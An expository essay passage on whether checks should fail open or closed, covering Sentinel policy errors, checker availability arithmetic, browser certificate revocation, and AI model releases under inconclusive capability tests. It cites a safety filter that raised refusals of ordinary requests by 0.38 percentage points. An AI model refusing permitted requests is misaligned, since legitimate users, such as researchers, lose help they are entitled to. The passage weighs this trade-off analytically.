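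These levels apply only if the rule runs. HashiCorp's *Sentinel Policy Check is hard failed on Soft mandatory Policies* distinguishes "Failed", for a violation, from "Errored", for a rule with a fault such as a syntax error or a missing library. Someone with the right permission can override a "Failed" result on a soft-mandatory rule, but nobody can override an "Errored" one, so a typing mistake in the rule stops the work until someone corrects it.

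One argument for this restriction is that a person who overrides a violation can see which risk they are accepting, whereas a rule that cannot run gives them no information about the configuration. But the restriction also applies to someone who has checked the configuration by hand and knows that it complies. HashiCorp's *Sentinel Polices Hard Failed An error occurred Unexpected EOF* describes a block that occurred although no rule had failed, because the file recording the existing systems had grown too large for Sentinel to read. The article recommends making the file smaller.

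### The cost of depending on every checker

If a required checker works 99.9% of the time and fails closed, its breakdowns stop 0.1% of items through no fault of their own. With $n$ independent checkers, each available a fraction $A$ of the time, the share of items that meet at least one breakdown is

$$1 - A^n.$$

For ten checkers at 99.9%, this is $1 - 0.999^{10}$, or about 1%.

Breakdowns can greatly reduce the precision of an otherwise excellent check. Suppose 1% of 100,000 changes are defective, and the checkers together catch 80% of the defects and never flag a sound change when they are all working.

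| Required checkers | Changes stopped by a breakdown | Sound changes among them | Precision of all stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99 | 89% |
| 10 | 996 | 986 | 45% |

With ten checkers, more than half of the stopped changes are sound, even though no checker has made a wrong finding. Availability therefore matters most for deterministic checks that raise few false alarms. For the CrossAudit model that flagged 16% of correct programs over eight readings, another 0.1% would make little difference.

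To keep the time when at least one checker is down to 0.1%, each of the ten would have to work 99.99% of the time. This calculation assumes that they fail independently. If each works 99.9% of the time but they share a network and always fail together, breakdowns still affect only 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year, but all ten stop at once.

Most breakdowns are temporary, so the company can hold a change until the checker recovers. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that waiting causes a loss of 1 and a missed defect causes a loss of 100. A checker that catches 80% of defects then prevents an average loss of 80 for each defective change it examines, so waiting is worthwhile if more than 1.25% of changes are defective. At the software company in the first section, 10% of changes were defective, so they should wait. In the table above, only 1% are defective, so letting them through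 would be slightly better.

This calculation assumes that breakdowns are unrelated to the changes. If an attacker can cause a breakdown, an unchecked item may be far more suspicious than an ordinary one.

### Why browsers stopped asking about certificates

Web browsers had this problem when checking website certificates. A website identifies itself with a certificate, which the certificate authority that issued it can revoke, for example after a thief steals the site's secret key. For years, many browsers used the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to ask the authority's server whether a certificate was still valid. If they got no answer, they usually opened the page anyway. Refusing to open it would have made a large part of the web unreachable whenever an authority's server was down. It would also have caused trouble on hotel and airport networks that block most traffic until the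 user logs in.

An attacker who uses a stolen certificate to impersonate a site usually has to control the victim's connection, and can therefore also block the browser's request to the certificate authority, so the check fails during the attack it was meant to stop. In 2012, Adam Langley, an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, compared it to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. Chrome stopped making most of these online checks and began downloading a short list of important revocations instead.

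By 2025, browsers and certificate authorities had largely moved away from the practice of asking the authority at each visit whether a certificate had been revoked. Firefox introduced CRLite, which regularly downloads a compressed record of revoked certificates so that the browser can check them on the user's computer. Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, switched off its OCSP service, which answered such requests, in August 2025. It did so partly for privacy, because it could see from each request which site someone was visiting. Let's Encrypt had also begun issuing certificates that last only six days. A stolen key for one of these certificates soon becomes useless, even if no revocation check works.

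Short certificate lifetimes make the system fail closed without an outside checker, because browsers already reject expired certificates. But sites then depend on timely renewal and go offline if they can't get it. Kubernetes similarly reduces its dependence on outside checkers by running rules inside the API server, which the project recommends where possible.

### Releasing a model when the tests are inconclusive

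A test can also finish without giving a clear answer. Before AI companies release a model, they test whether it could help someone cause a catastrophe. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which aim to prevent the theft of the model and its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed these safeguards, but could no longer rule it out because the model had clearly done better than its predecessor on the relevant tests.

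Anthropic later explained that the doubt was about whether the model could help people with only a basic scientific education develop such weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed it to use stronger safeguards than it was sure it needed. Acting early also gave it time to test and improve them. Anthropic did rule out the need for the next level of protection.

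The inconclusive result prevented a release with the weaker safeguards, but it didn't prevent the release. This is a useful alternative to failing open or closed, and is unlike the GPU-code audit's withheld certificates, which left the kernel undelivered. Let $q$ be the chance that the model has the dangerous capability, $L$ the expected harm if it does and goes out without the extra safeguards, $e$ the share of that harm that the safeguards prevent, and $C$ their cost. They are worthwhile if

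$$q > \frac{C}{eL}.$$

If the safeguards prevent half of the harm $L$ and cost a thousandth of it, they are worthwhile once the chance $q$ of that harm exceeds 0.2%, even if the company thinks the model is probably safe. But nobody can measure $q$ or $L$ well, so a developer could justify almost any decision by choosing suitable numbers.

Some of the burden falls on users. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of its filters for dangerous requests and answers, the filters increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million requests, and raised computing costs by 23.7%. The safeguards also take staff time, and researchers with legitimate questions about dangerous germs or chemicals are likely to be refused more often than most people.

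Requiring safeguards when a test result is doubtful gives a developer a reason to improve its tests, because a better test might show that the safeguards are unnecessary. If doubtful results counted as passes, a developer could benefit from weak tests. But as models become more capable, tests may no longer be able to rule out danger for any of them. Every new model would then get the safeguards, and the test result would no longer affect the decision.

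Anthropic's policy in May 2025 required the company to treat a model as dangerous if a full assessment couldn't show otherwise. When Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026, it acknowledged that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. It had responded by adding safeguards, but said such uncertain evidence was a weak basis for persuading the rest of the industry to act.

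Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group reviews the test results and can conclude that a model has reached a threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability and turned on the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.
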